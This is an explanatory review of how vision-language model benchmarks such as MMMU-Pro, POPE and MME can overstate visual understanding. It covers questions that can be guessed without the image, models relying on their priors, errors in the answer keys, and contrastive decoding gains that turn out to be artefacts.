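The second- and third-place models swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, which the paper takes as a sign that guessing had partly inflated the original rankings. But the new gaps between those two models are only 2.0 and 1.1 points, and with so few questions left, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. GPT-5.1's eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro disappeared, though, and that change is harder to explain as noise.

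Many of the questions B-Clean removes may be good ones. If three models guess independently on a five-option question that can't be answered without the image, the chance that at least one gets it right is 1 − (4/5)³, or 49%. B-Clean would therefore remove about half of such questions by chance, and 58% of those with four options. *DatBench* gives the general formula for N options and M guessers, 1 − (1 − 1/N)^M.

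The overlap between the models' correct blind answers suggests how much luck was involved. If a question's wording reveals the answer, all three models should get it right, so their correct answers should fall on the same questions. If the three sets of correct answers had been unrelated, about 219 MicroVQA questions would have survived, and 240 did. So MicroVQA does not have a large set of questions that every model can answer from the text. More likely, the wording of many questions makes some options look better than others, and each model guesses correctly on a different set of them. On MMMU-Pro, 428 questions survived, compared with an expected 251, which suggests that more of its questions really can be answered without the image.

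B-Clean also lowers the scores on the questions it keeps. If GPT-5.1 gives the same answer to a question with or without the image, B-Clean removes the question when that answer is right and keeps it when it is wrong. GPT-5.1 therefore scores 0% on the questions of this kind that remain, although guessing would get 20%. This may be why it scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, which is below chance. As Asadi and colleagues say, the cleaned scores are only good for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

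### Filters that allow for luck

The DatologyAI team ran 27 models with 1 to 10 billion parameters on 33 datasets without the images. With that many models guessing, at least one would almost always be right by chance, so B-Clean's rule would remove over 99.9% of four-option questions that can't be answered without the image. The team therefore set a threshold for each type of question. It removed an open question if any model answered it correctly, but required more correct models for multiple choice and for counting tasks where most answers are small numbers. This filter removed 72% of the questions in the general category, which includes MMMU-Pro, MMBench and VQA v2.

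*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (Ok, Kang and Lee, 2026) uses a milder rule, removing a question when models without images score at least two thirds on it on average. This filter flags 28% of VQA v2, where the DatologyAI team found that models could answer over 70% of the questions from text alone. It flags 9% of MMMU-Pro, compared with the 75% that B-Clean removed. The filter also relied on fairly small open models, while B-Clean used some of the best models of 2025. A claim that three quarters of a benchmark does not need the image is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule and models were used.

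*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) handles luck more carefully, though its test has no images. It looks for legal exam questions that a model can answer from the options alone. The model attempts each question eight times, with the options shuffled, and the question is removed only if at least five attempts are right. With four options, a pure guesser would manage that less than 3% of the time. The model answered 1,419 questions correctly all eight times, where luck would explain fewer than one, so these questions clearly can be answered from the options alone. The study reports scores for different models from the one that selects the questions, so the selection doesn't push those scores down as B-Clean's does. The same approach would work for visual benchmarks, although it takes eight times as many answers.

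Filtering out questions that models can answer without the image may not work permanently. When Yue and colleagues made MMMU-Pro in 2024, they removed the questions that text-only models could usually answer, yet the three models in *Mirage* still answered 45–50% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images.

Filtering out questions that a model can guess without the image also skews a benchmark toward unusual cases. Most toilets are white, so the filter drops questions about the color of white toilets and keeps those about pink ones. Ordinary cases still matter to users, since someone who asks for the price of a jar wants the model to read the label even when the price is the usual one. A benchmark with only unusual cases is good at exposing models that rely on their language prior, but it no longer represents the pictures people normally take.

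### Tests with much lower text-only scores

Singla and colleagues built a benchmark in 2026 to separate the effect of a question's wording from that of the image. They took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. It based three of them on the original question or on smaller questions about what the image shows, and the fourth on the image alone. The tested models answered in their own words, and a language model graded the answers.

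Without the images, six open models got only 1–9% right. Even on the original questions they scored 5–9%, compared with 40–69% with the images. These questions came from datasets such as GQA, ScienceQA and AI2D, in which other researchers have found many questions that models can answer without the image. Ok and colleagues flag 53% of AI2D, but there the model can choose from a list of answers. Without the list, a model can't guess from the options or use clues in them, so answer format probably explains a good part of the difference from *Mirage*.

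These scores may also be low because Singla and colleagues ran only smaller open models without images, and because a model that replied that it could not see a picture would have counted as wrong. Accuracy with the image fell sharply on their questions written from the image alone, from 49.8% to 10.0% for Phi-4 Multimodal and from 69.3% to 42.0% for Qwen3.5-9B. But human reviewers had to correct 43% of the generated answers to these questions, so some of the questions may simply have been unclear.

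Two-option questions can also be hard to answer without the image. For *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 960 questions from ten visual benchmarks and reduced the options for each to the right answer and one wrong one. Twenty models scored between 57% and 94% with the images and between 49% and 60% without them, where chance is 50%. The raw ratio would greatly exaggerate how well models do without the images, because it includes the score expected from chance. A model with the highest score in both conditions, 93.5% with images and 60% without, would have a raw ratio of 64% but a corrected ratio of 23%. Many of the questions come from tests such as MMVP and Winoground, which use closely matched images or captions, and this helps explain why the text alone is of so little use.

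Text-only accuracy also varies with the subject. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) covered ten kinds of image, from chest X-rays to documents and video frames. At least one of five models got 46% of the questions right without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the kind, so an average across all ten is a poor guide to any one of them.

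### Why models answer anyway

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called *Mirage* damning and concluded that many jobs requiring visual understanding are probably safe until entirely new techniques arrive. His conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim models never use images, and in their results on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, images raised scores by 17 to 40 percentage points.

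In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) investigate what causes mirages and propose that they come in two forms. The first is a textual bias, where the model answers from the question alone, and the second is a spurious image, where it forms an internal representation of something it has not seen and answers as if it had. Removing guessable questions from a benchmark would deal with textual biases but do little about spurious images.

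To look for signs of this inside the models, Ben-Levi and colleagues compared each model's replies with and without the image. They labelled a reply as mirage-like if the answer was the same in both cases and the wording was very similar. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict this label from the model's internal activity. The best probes used the difference in activity with and without the image and were right up to 98% of the time. Some of that accuracy is to be expected, because the label depends on how similar the two replies are, and similar replies should produce similar activity. Probes that used only the activity with the image had accuracies mostly between 57% and 81% when trained on closely matched examples.

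The case for two forms rests on differences between benchmarks. The paper's Prior Harnessing Index measures how much the question text helps a model towards the right answer:

PHI = log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | "What is the answer?")

For one small model, Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question made the right answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, which means the question made the right answer less likely. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that mirages on VQA-RAD are mostly spurious images, while those on MMMU-Pro are a mixture. However, a multiple-choice question also lists the letters the model can answer with, and this alone could raise the index. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two forms as a hypothesis and say that testing it will require experiments that directly change the model's internal activity.

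Ahmed and colleagues look to training for an explanation. A model that ignores images can come close to the lowest possible training error if the image adds little once the question is known. In their notation, the gap between the two is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H measures the uncertainty about the answer A, first given only the question Q and then given the image V as well. If most toilets in the training data are white, then seeing the toilet reduces the uncertainty only slightly, and training gives the model little reason to look. Standard training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so a model never learns what to do when it gets one.

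They therefore trained models on questions with the right image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, and taught them to decline when the image was blank or wrong. Across 15 training runs with ten models, the share of mirages on blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. As a side effect, models sometimes declined when the image was right. One model, trained four times, did so between 3.5% and 25% of the time.

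Text-only accuracy is harder to interpret when a model has learned to decline questions about missing images. Such a model will score near zero without images, which is the correct behavior. But when an image is present, it may still rely on the same guesses it made before it learned to decline. Low text-only accuracy can therefore mean that the questions require vision, or just that the model declines to answer without an image.

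### Better scores from training without images

Training can raise a model's score without teaching it to see, even when the improvement depends on having images at test time. Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on geometry problems with diagrams by rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on new problems, initially 17.5%, rose by 23.8 percentage points. When they repeated the training with a plain gray rectangle in place of every diagram, accuracy on problems with real diagrams still rose by 12.5 points, about half as much. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training with gray rectangles produced 78% of the improvement that training with real diagrams did.

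The pattern was the same on problems where the original model had already given a readable answer, so better formatting does not explain the result. The gray-trained model's gain nearly vanished when the diagrams were removed at test time, so it seems to have become better at using visual information it could already extract. A metric that subtracts the text-only score, such as MMStar's visual gain, would count this improvement as visual even though the training contained no visual information.

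Longer training with real diagrams had a worse effect. After 400 steps, two versions of the small model scored 43.6% and 45.3% on the geometry problems, but their accuracy at finding a named point in a diagram and reading its coordinate fell from 45.5% to about 41%. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues designed questions that a model could not answer without searching the image, such as the coordinate of the lowest point, and made pairs of images in which only that point moved. Training on these raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding such points from 42.5% to 87.5%, but training with gray images gave almost none of the gain.

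### Why POPE and MME are different

The criticism in *Mirage* mostly doesn't apply to POPE and MME, because models score near chance on both without the images. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) found this with seven open models in *Seeing without Looking*. Both benchmarks have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, and a question like "Is there a car in the image?" contains few clues to the answer.

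Filtering out guessable questions can make POPE a worse test. The filter that Ok and colleagues use flags exactly 4,500 of POPE's 9,000 questions. Half of the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", so the models most likely gave the same default answer to nearly every question when they had no image. If so, removing the flagged questions would leave only questions with the same correct answer.

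## Do correct answers on POPE and MME depend on the object in question?

Correct answers on POPE and MME depend only partly on the object in question. Models often still answer "yes" when that object is hidden. Lan and colleagues tested seven open models by withholding images altogether, degrading whole images, hiding or replacing single objects, and changing the form of the questions.

### Blacked-out and noisy pictures

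Lan and colleagues used 300 of POPE's 9,000 questions and all of MME. When shown an entirely black picture instead of the original, the models scored 50–57% on POPE and 50–56% on MME. Blacking out three quarters of each picture lowered their scores from 94–98% to 76–81% on POPE and from 79–92% to 66–81% on MME. On average, they kept 62% of their margin above chance on POPE and 68% on MME.

The bottom-right quarter always stayed visible, so a large object such as a table might still be partly in view. The answer key also stayed the same, so if the black area covers the only dog, "no" is marked wrong even though it correctly describes what remains.

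The accuracy figures also combine results for present and absent objects, which the blackout affected very differently. In a version of the test that allowed "unknown" as an answer, the blackout lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on absent objects only from 99% to 96%, but its hit rate on present objects fell from 95% to 58%. Five of the other six models had hit rates of 59–67%, and Gemma-3-12B had 82%. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, and "no" is still the correct answer to these when part of the picture is blacked out, so a model that sees less and answers "no" more often still does well on them. Four of the models answered "no" to every question about an entirely black picture and scored exactly 50%.

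When random noise made up 75% of the image, accuracy fell by 20 to 40 points on POPE but only 8 to 11 on MME. Most of MME's images show things such as landmarks and film posters, which a model can often recognise from coarse features, while a POPE question may be about a cup that the noise has hidden.

In another experiment, Lan and colleagues deleted visual tokens at random before they reached the language model. Deleting 75% of them lowered the POPE scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B by about 3%, and two larger models showed no steady decline. These small effects are not very surprising, because random deletion usually leaves some of an object's tokens in place. On a grid of 24 by 24 tokens, an object that fills 2% of the picture covers about 12 tokens, and the chance of losing all 12 is 0.75¹², or about 3%. The encoder has also already mixed information between patches, as the paper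 acknowledges, so the remaining tokens may contain traces of the deleted ones.

The 300 POPE questions were probably easy. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 94% of them right, over 10 points more than Xing and colleagues reported for LLaVA-1.5 even with random sampling. The standard error with 300 questions is only about 1.4 points, so luck does not explain the gap. Lan and colleagues don't specify which sampling rule produced their questions. If the rule was random sampling, a quarter of the picture would often be enough to rule out the absent objects. The blackout might have lowered accuracy more with adversarial questions.

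### Hiding and replacing the object

For the object-level tests, Lan and colleagues kept only questions whose correct answer was "yes". They used GPT-5 to extract the object's name from the question and two vision programs to locate the object and trace its outline. They then edited the picture in one of three ways:

- Mask: they blacked out only the object's own pixels.
- Box: they blacked out the whole rectangle around the object.
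- Replacement: they had Gemini 3 put an unrelated object in its place and checked the results by hand.

The table gives accuracy on the 300 POPE questions, followed by the share of "yes" answers in the object-level tests.

| Model | POPE accuracy | "Yes", object visible | "Yes", mask | "Yes", box | "Yes", replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94% | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94% | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
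| InternVL3-8B | 98% | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97% | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95% | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Molmo-7B | 95% | 94% | 67% | 46% | not tested |

The mask results are the weakest evidence against the models, because a mask that follows the outline of a dog leaves a black dog shape, and a person would probably answer "yes" too. Every model said "yes" less often when a box hid the outline, although some of that drop may come from the box also hiding the immediate surroundings.

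Replacement is a fairer test because the correct answer changes to "no". The models still said "yes" 27–63% of the time. The test has no separate control questions with the answer "no", but the same six models wrongly confirmed only 1–12% of the absent objects in unedited POPE pictures (in the version that allowed "unknown"), so a general habit of saying "yes" can't explain the result. With 117 edited pictures, each rate has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the three models at 34–37% are effectively tied. The 36-point range across all six is too large to be sampling error, yet it doesn't show in their ordinary POPE scores, which differ by only four points.

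On MME, "yes" answers depended more on the object. Across the seven models, the share of "yes" answers fell from 74–85% with the object visible to 48–65% with the mask and 20–45% with the box. Many MME questions are about a property of the object, such as its colour or name, and the rest of the scene helps less with those.

### The decision margin

A yes-or-no answer shows which option a model prefers but not by how much. Lan and colleagues measured the preference with a decision margin, calculated from the probabilities of the first word of the answer:

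Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

A margin of 0 means the two answers are equally likely. The average margins on 149 POPE questions about objects that were in the image were as follows.

| Picture | Average margin | Odds of "yes" at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.56 | 96 to 1 |
| Mask | 2.20 | 9 to 1 |
| Box | 1.14 | 3 to 1 |
| Replacement | 1.05 | 3 to 1 |
| Entirely black | −0.14 | about even |

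The mask lowered the margin for 86% of the questions. Most answers stayed the same because the margin started large and rarely fell below zero. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure most of the object's effect on the model.

### Adding an "unknown" option

Lan and colleagues also let the models answer "unknown". No model did so more than 9% of the time when three quarters of the image was black, and only InternVL3-8B did so at all (11%) when the entire image was black. They treat this as a limited ability to express uncertainty, but "no" is the correct answer to "Is there a dog in the image?" when the image is entirely black.

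Heavy noise is a better test because it may hide something. Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" for 81% of the pictures with 75% noise and Gemma-3-12B for 78%, while four of the other five models chose it for at most 3%. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy fell from 60% to 15% when "unknown" was offered, because that answer counted as wrong. POPE would penalise the models that best recognise when they can't see enough if it were scored this way.

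Two further tests did not use yes-or-no questions. In the first, the models had to list the most likely objects in the picture. The name of the object in question had a median rank of 85 among the possible first words of the answer when the object was there and 458 after replacement. Lan and colleagues infer that models represent the object only weakly even when it is visible. A low rank is weak evidence for this, because a list can begin with any of the objects in the picture or with a word like "The".

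The second test used AMBER, a benchmark that asks for free descriptions. With three quarters of each picture blacked out, 9–12% of the objects the models mentioned were false, up from 5–8%, and the descriptions covered 27–43% of the labelled content, down from 38–65%. So the models tolerate missing visual information in free descriptions as well as in closed questions.

### Context, redundancy or language prior

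Lan and colleagues offer three explanations for their results: models may rely on coarse cues from the scene, images may contain redundant information, or models may answer from a language prior. Different experiments support different explanations.

Redundancy explains the results with deleted tokens well and those with the blackout partly. It can't explain the "yes" answers after replacement, because the object is no longer there. The wording of the question alone can't explain them either, since the margin was about zero with a black picture. The best explanation is that the model infers the object from the scene, for example a sink from a kitchen, using both the picture and what it has learned about kitchens. The language prior may still contribute, but only when the picture shows a scene.

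The paper also suggests a cause inside the image encoder. Tokens from different parts of a picture grow more alike in the deeper layers, so details about individual objects might get lost. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) found evidence for a cause in the language model instead. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output to distinguish pictures of animals with four legs from those with five, and it was right 95% of the time. The full model, a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, was right 50% of the time because it almost always answered "four". However, the editing that added the fifth leg may have left other traces in the pictures that helped the classifier.

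### Is it an error to infer an object from its setting?

People also use context. If a black patch covers a baseball fielder's hand, most people would say that there is a glove under it. Bayes' rule shows when this is reasonable. For an object O, a setting S and the pixels X where the object would be,

log odds(O | S, X) = log odds(O | S) + log [p(X | O, S) / p(X | not O, S)]

The first term on the right reflects how likely the object is given the setting, and the second is the additional evidence from the pixels. A black rectangle makes the second term nearly zero, so "yes" is the best guess if the setting makes the object likely. If the pixels clearly show a teapot instead of a glove, the second term is strongly negative and should outweigh the first.

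By this standard, answering "yes" is mostly defensible when the object is masked or boxed, but wrong when it has been replaced. The models partly followed this rule. All six that were tested both ways answered "yes" less often after replacement than with a box. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of "yes" answers fell from 84% to 34%. Lan and colleagues didn't show the edited pictures to people, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors a careful viewer would also make.

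Whether a good guess is acceptable also depends on the request. A guess wouldn't be acceptable if a user asked for the price on a hidden label. POPE's question doesn't specify whether the object has to be visible or only likely to be there.

### Erased objects and missing parts

A cleaner test erases the object and fills in the background, leaving no silhouette. *BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024) did this with 500 COCO photographs from the same part of the collection that POPE uses. An automatic tool made 1,727 edited versions, and people then removed leftover shadows and fragments, such as a cat's tail, that could reveal the object.

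Each question about an erased object has four possible outcomes:

| | "No" after erasing | "Yes" after erasing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" before | True understanding | Stubbornness ("yes") |
| "No" before | Stubbornness ("no") | Ignorance |

As in other paired tests, random guessing scores 25% on true understanding. A fifth measure, indecision, is the share of questions about other objects for which the answer switches between right and wrong after the edit. Moon and colleagues observed that models tended to give the same answer before and after the edit. However, they tested models from the LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl generation, some of which said "yes" to nearly everything.

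Much newer models have a similar problem with parts of objects. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part, such as a kettle's spout or a bicycle's handlebar, from photographs of ordinary objects. In October 2026, they asked nine models released that year whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models correctly answered "not visible" for 40–70% of the 452 edited pictures. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best with 70%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol got 47%. On the originals, all nine were right 94–100% of the time, so they could recognise the parts.

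Three people who didn't know which pictures were edited got 98% of the edited ones right. This figure is somewhat inflated, because Luo and colleagues redid the edits that most of these people had misjudged. Still, all nine models failed on 73 pictures where most of the people saw that the part was missing. After answering, the models received a second message saying that an object detector had not found the part, but 44–85% of the wrong answers remained wrong.

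These error rates don't apply to POPE, because a kettle is much more likely to have a spout than a street is to have a car, and a missing part is a smaller change than a missing object. But the test, which uses real photographs and compares models with people, shows that current models can still follow expectation over clear visual evidence.

### Pictures that contradict expectation

Most ordinary photographs match expectations, so a model can score well by relying on either the picture or those expectations. Vo and colleagues made pictures that contradict expectations, such as a puma with five legs, a shoe with a fourth Adidas stripe and a chessboard with an extra row. They tested five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, with neutral questions like "How many legs does this animal have?"

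All five models answered correctly on every unaltered picture. On the altered pictures they averaged 17% correct, and about three quarters of their answers matched what common knowledge suggests. The average covers seven tasks. On one of these, a set of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, the models scored 51%, close to chance. They averaged 11% on the other six tasks, and only 2% on the one about animal legs. People working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96%.

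Even on yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models were right about 100% of the time for the original pictures but 25% of the time for the altered ones. Telling them to rely only on the image raised counting accuracy by two points, while removing the background raised it by 21. This again suggests that the background prompts the models to give the expected answer.

The expectation can also come entirely from the picture. In one task, Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks followed a regular pattern except in one cell. No model could have known these grids from training, but the models answered correctly about the odd cell 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells.

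Images of things like five-legged pumas rarely matter in practice, so *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,500 questions about scenes that are unusual but possible, such as a square watermelon. The pictures are a mix of real and generated. In one example, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked what he wrote, most of the models answered 114.

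Models have different priors, so Ma and colleagues first asked each model to answer without the picture. They removed the questions it got right and measured how often it repeated its earlier answer on the rest when given the picture. They call this share the prior adherence rate.

| Model | Prior adherence rate | Correct with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.6% | 68.0% |
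| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% | 65.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.0% | 63.0% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 51.5% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.0% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 63.2% | 28.8% |

Without the picture, GPT-5.5 got only 39 of the 4,500 questions right, far fewer than the quarter expected from random guessing among four options, so answering from prior expectations almost always gives a wrong answer. When it was wrong with the picture, it gave the same answer as it had without the picture 87% of the time. If its errors came only from misreading the picture, they should have been spread more evenly over the three wrong options, unless the model defaults to the expected answer whenever it can't make out the picture. The test doesn't separate errors of perception from errors caused by expectation, because it has no matching pictures of ordinary scenes.

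In all six families of open models in Ma and colleagues' results, the largest model had a lower prior adherence rate than the smallest. This suggests that larger models are better at resisting their priors, although Ma and colleagues conclude that they are not. Vo and colleagues, however, found signs that larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL tended to be more biased on the altered pictures. Model size may affect counting an extra leg differently from recognising an unusual scene.

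## What can change a POPE score besides better perception?

A POPE score can change by several points without any change in the model's perception. Errors in the answer key, the model's tendency to answer "yes", chance, and training on similar material can each cause this, and their effects are often as large as the gaps between competing models.

### Wrong answers in the key

POPE's answer key comes from COCO's labels. For *RePOPE*, two people rechecked all 500 images and agreed on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for every question. The "yes" questions are the same in all three versions of POPE, so they need only one row in the table.

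| Answer in POPE's key | Version | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | All three | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No" | Random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No" | Popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No" | Adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" answers in POPE's answer key involve a similar object, such as a scooter labeled as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, or a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The wrong "no" answers involve objects that are easy to miss, such as people behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Ambiguous cases include whether a teddy bear is a bear. *RePOPE* describes the error rate on "no" questions as rising from random to popular to adversarial, but only the rate of ambiguous cases follows that pattern. Outright errors are slightly more common in the popular version than in the adversarial one.

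*Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) had earlier corrected POPE and found the same kinds of problems, including a plate labelled as a bowl and a table that may or may not be a dining table, since it has only a bag on it.

Because of these errors, an observer who always knew what was in the picture would not score 100%. The observer could match the answer key on at most 90.7% of the "yes" questions, because the other 9.3% are about objects that aren't there. In the random version, the maximum for "no" questions is 99.7%, so the highest possible accuracy is the average of the two, 95.2%. The observer's score would also depend on how often they agreed with the key on ambiguous questions.

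| Perfect observer's accuracy | Agrees on all ambiguous questions | Agrees on half | Agrees on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.2% | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| Popular | 94.1% | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| Adversarial | 94.3% | 89.0% | 83.7% |

A model can match more than 90.7% of POPE's "yes" labels only by confirming objects that aren't there. Five of the 17 models tested for *RePOPE* did so, and they were the top five on the original random version. One of them, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, answered "yes" to 95.9% of the questions labeled "yes", so at least 78 of its 1,439 answers counted as correct were hallucinations.

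*RePOPE* then corrected the wrong answers, removed the ambiguous questions and ranked the models again. These are the results for the random version, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Hit rate, original key | F1, original key | F1, corrected key |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 93.5% | 94.7 (1) | 95.0 (4) |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 92.7% | 94.5 (2) | 94.9 (5) |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 95.9% | 94.5 (3) | 92.8 (15) |
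| InternVL2.5-8B | 92.1% | 94.3 (4) | 94.9 (6) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 91.2% | 92.6 (5) | 92.5 (16) |
| Ovis2-4B | 86.3% | 91.8 (8) | 95.9 (1) |
| Ovis2-8B | 86.0% | 91.7 (9) | 95.9 (2) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 83.1% | 90.4 (12) | 95.5 (3) |

Some of this reshuffling comes from F1 itself. After the corrections, only 42% of the questions have the answer "yes", so each false alarm lowers F1 more. If present and absent objects count equally, Ovis2-4B and InternVL2.5-26B nearly tie, at 96.5% and 96.2%. InternVL2.5-26B's original three-point lead still came from the answer key. False alarms also nearly doubled for most models in the random version (from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B), because the original key wrongly had "yes" as the answer to many of those questions.

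Some of the false alarms that POPE counts are not clear mistakes. *DASH* (2025) rechecked the images behind the few false alarms that current models still produced and found 31 of them (22.6%) ambiguous.

### Missing and doubtful labels in COCO

Wider checks of COCO suggest that it has many more missing labels than *RePOPE* found. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel the 5,000 images of COCO's 2017 validation set. This raised the number of labelled objects by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. Part of the increase comes from labelling individual objects that COCO had marked as a group. In a separate check of 600 images, experts judged that the original labels missed 13.1% of the visible objects and the new ones missed 6.1%.

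These numbers matter less for POPE than they seem to. POPE tests only whether an image contains a person, so a missing label for the tenth person in a crowd doesn't affect the score. Most of the missing objects were also small or unclear. Only 2,685 of the roughly 16,200 missing objects were at least 40 pixels tall and had a class that annotators agreed on with 80% confidence.

A wrong label can do more damage. In *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues found 410 pairs of nearly identical outlines in the same validation set, often with two different labels for one object. Some calves, for instance, are labeled both "cow" and "sheep". If a POPE question asked whether such a picture contained a sheep, the expected answer would be "yes", and a model that correctly answered "no" would lose the point. This fits the finding in *RePOPE* that wrong "yes" answers were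 much more common than wrong "no" answers in POPE's answer key.

### A better score with more hallucinations

Researchers often use POPE to test methods for reducing hallucination. One popular family of methods, contrastive decoding, needs no extra training. The model processes each question twice, once normally and once in a weakened form, and the method subtracts part of the weakened result:

new score = (1 + α) × normal score − α × weakened score

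The scores here are the model's raw scores for each possible next word, and α sets the strength of the correction. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) weakens the model by adding noise to the image, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) by adding a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) by keeping only the visual tokens that receive the least attention from the model. The weakened model should rely more on its language prior, so subtracting its scores should remove objects that come from the prior and keep those that come from the image.

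Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that the methods do nothing of the kind. They published yes rates next to accuracies, which is enough to work out how many hallucinations each method produced. Half of POPE's questions are about present objects, so with H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

accuracy = (H + 1 − F) / 2

yes rate = (H + F) / 2

Adding and subtracting these two equations gives

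H = accuracy + yes rate − 0.5

F = yes rate − accuracy + 0.5

The table applies the formulas to LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO images. The "prompt" and "near-ties" rows show sham methods that Yin and colleagues invented for comparison. The "prompt" method adds an instruction to answer "yes" if possible, and the "near-ties" method changes the answer to "yes" whenever "yes" and "no" have similar probabilities.

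| Version and method | Accuracy | Yes rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no method | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| Random, VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| Random, SID | 87.9% | 42.4% | 80.3% | 4.5% |
| Random, prompt | 87.6% | 40.2% | 77.8% | 2.6% |
| Random, near-ties | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% |
| Adversarial, no method | 83.6% | 42.6% | 76.2% | 9.0% |
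| Adversarial, VCD | 81.9% | 53.1% | 85.0% | 21.2% |

With VCD, the model's accuracy on the random version of POPE rose by 1.5 points and its F1 by almost 3, which POPE counts as less hallucination. But its false confirmations nearly quadrupled, from about 32 to 117 out of 1,500. The scores still rose because the model also confirmed another 130 objects that the answer key lists as present, which outweighed the extra errors.

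The model became more ready to say "yes", and its response criterion, c, fell from 0.66 to 0.19. It didn't become better at telling present objects from absent ones, since d′, the measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, fell from about 2.75 to 2.45. In the adversarial version, the same shift toward "yes" added more false alarms than hits, so accuracy fell.

Yin and colleagues attribute the shift to the weakened pass, in which the model can't detect the object through the image noise and tends to answer "no". Subtracting that result pushes the final answer towards "yes". This raises accuracy where the model answered "yes" too rarely, as LLaVA-1.5 appeared to do on COCO, but lowers it where the model already answered "yes" too often. On adversarial questions about GQA images, VCD raised the yes rate from 54.0% to 63.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

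Errors in the answer key make VCD's gain look even weaker. If a perfect observer agreed with the key on half of the ambiguous questions, the correct yes rate for the random version would be about 42%, not 50%. LLaVA-1.5 was already close to that at 39.2%, and VCD raised its yes rate above it, to 46.4%.

### Sampling and greedy decoding

A model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Two common ways to pick a word are greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely one, and sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. Sampling gives livelier prose but makes little sense for a yes-or-no question.

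In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 was asked whether a picture without a cell phone contained one, and it gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always answers "no", which is correct, but sampling answers "yes" 8.8% of the time. Across the random version of POPE, sampling lowered the model's accuracy from 87.1% to 83.6%.

Contrastive methods usually add a rule, the adaptive plausibility constraint, which removes every word whose probability is less than β times that of the most likely word. With the usual β of 0.1 and only two possible answers, the rule removes the less likely one whenever its probability is below β / (1 + β), or 9.1%. In the cell phone example, this leaves only "no". The rule makes sampling behave like greedy decoding on the questions where the model is most confident, so a method that includes it will beat ordinary sampling even if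 the contrast has no effect.

Yin and colleagues tested the rule alone. In the popular version on GQA images, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy with sampling from 77.3% to 78.6%, while VCD, which includes the rule, reached 78.7%. Greedy decoding reached 84.0% on the same questions without either. They claim that the rule accounts for nearly all of VCD's gain. That is true of the GQA result but not of the random version on COCO images, where the rule raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.4% and VCD raised it to 87.8%. The shift towards "yes" probably explains most of the remaining gain.

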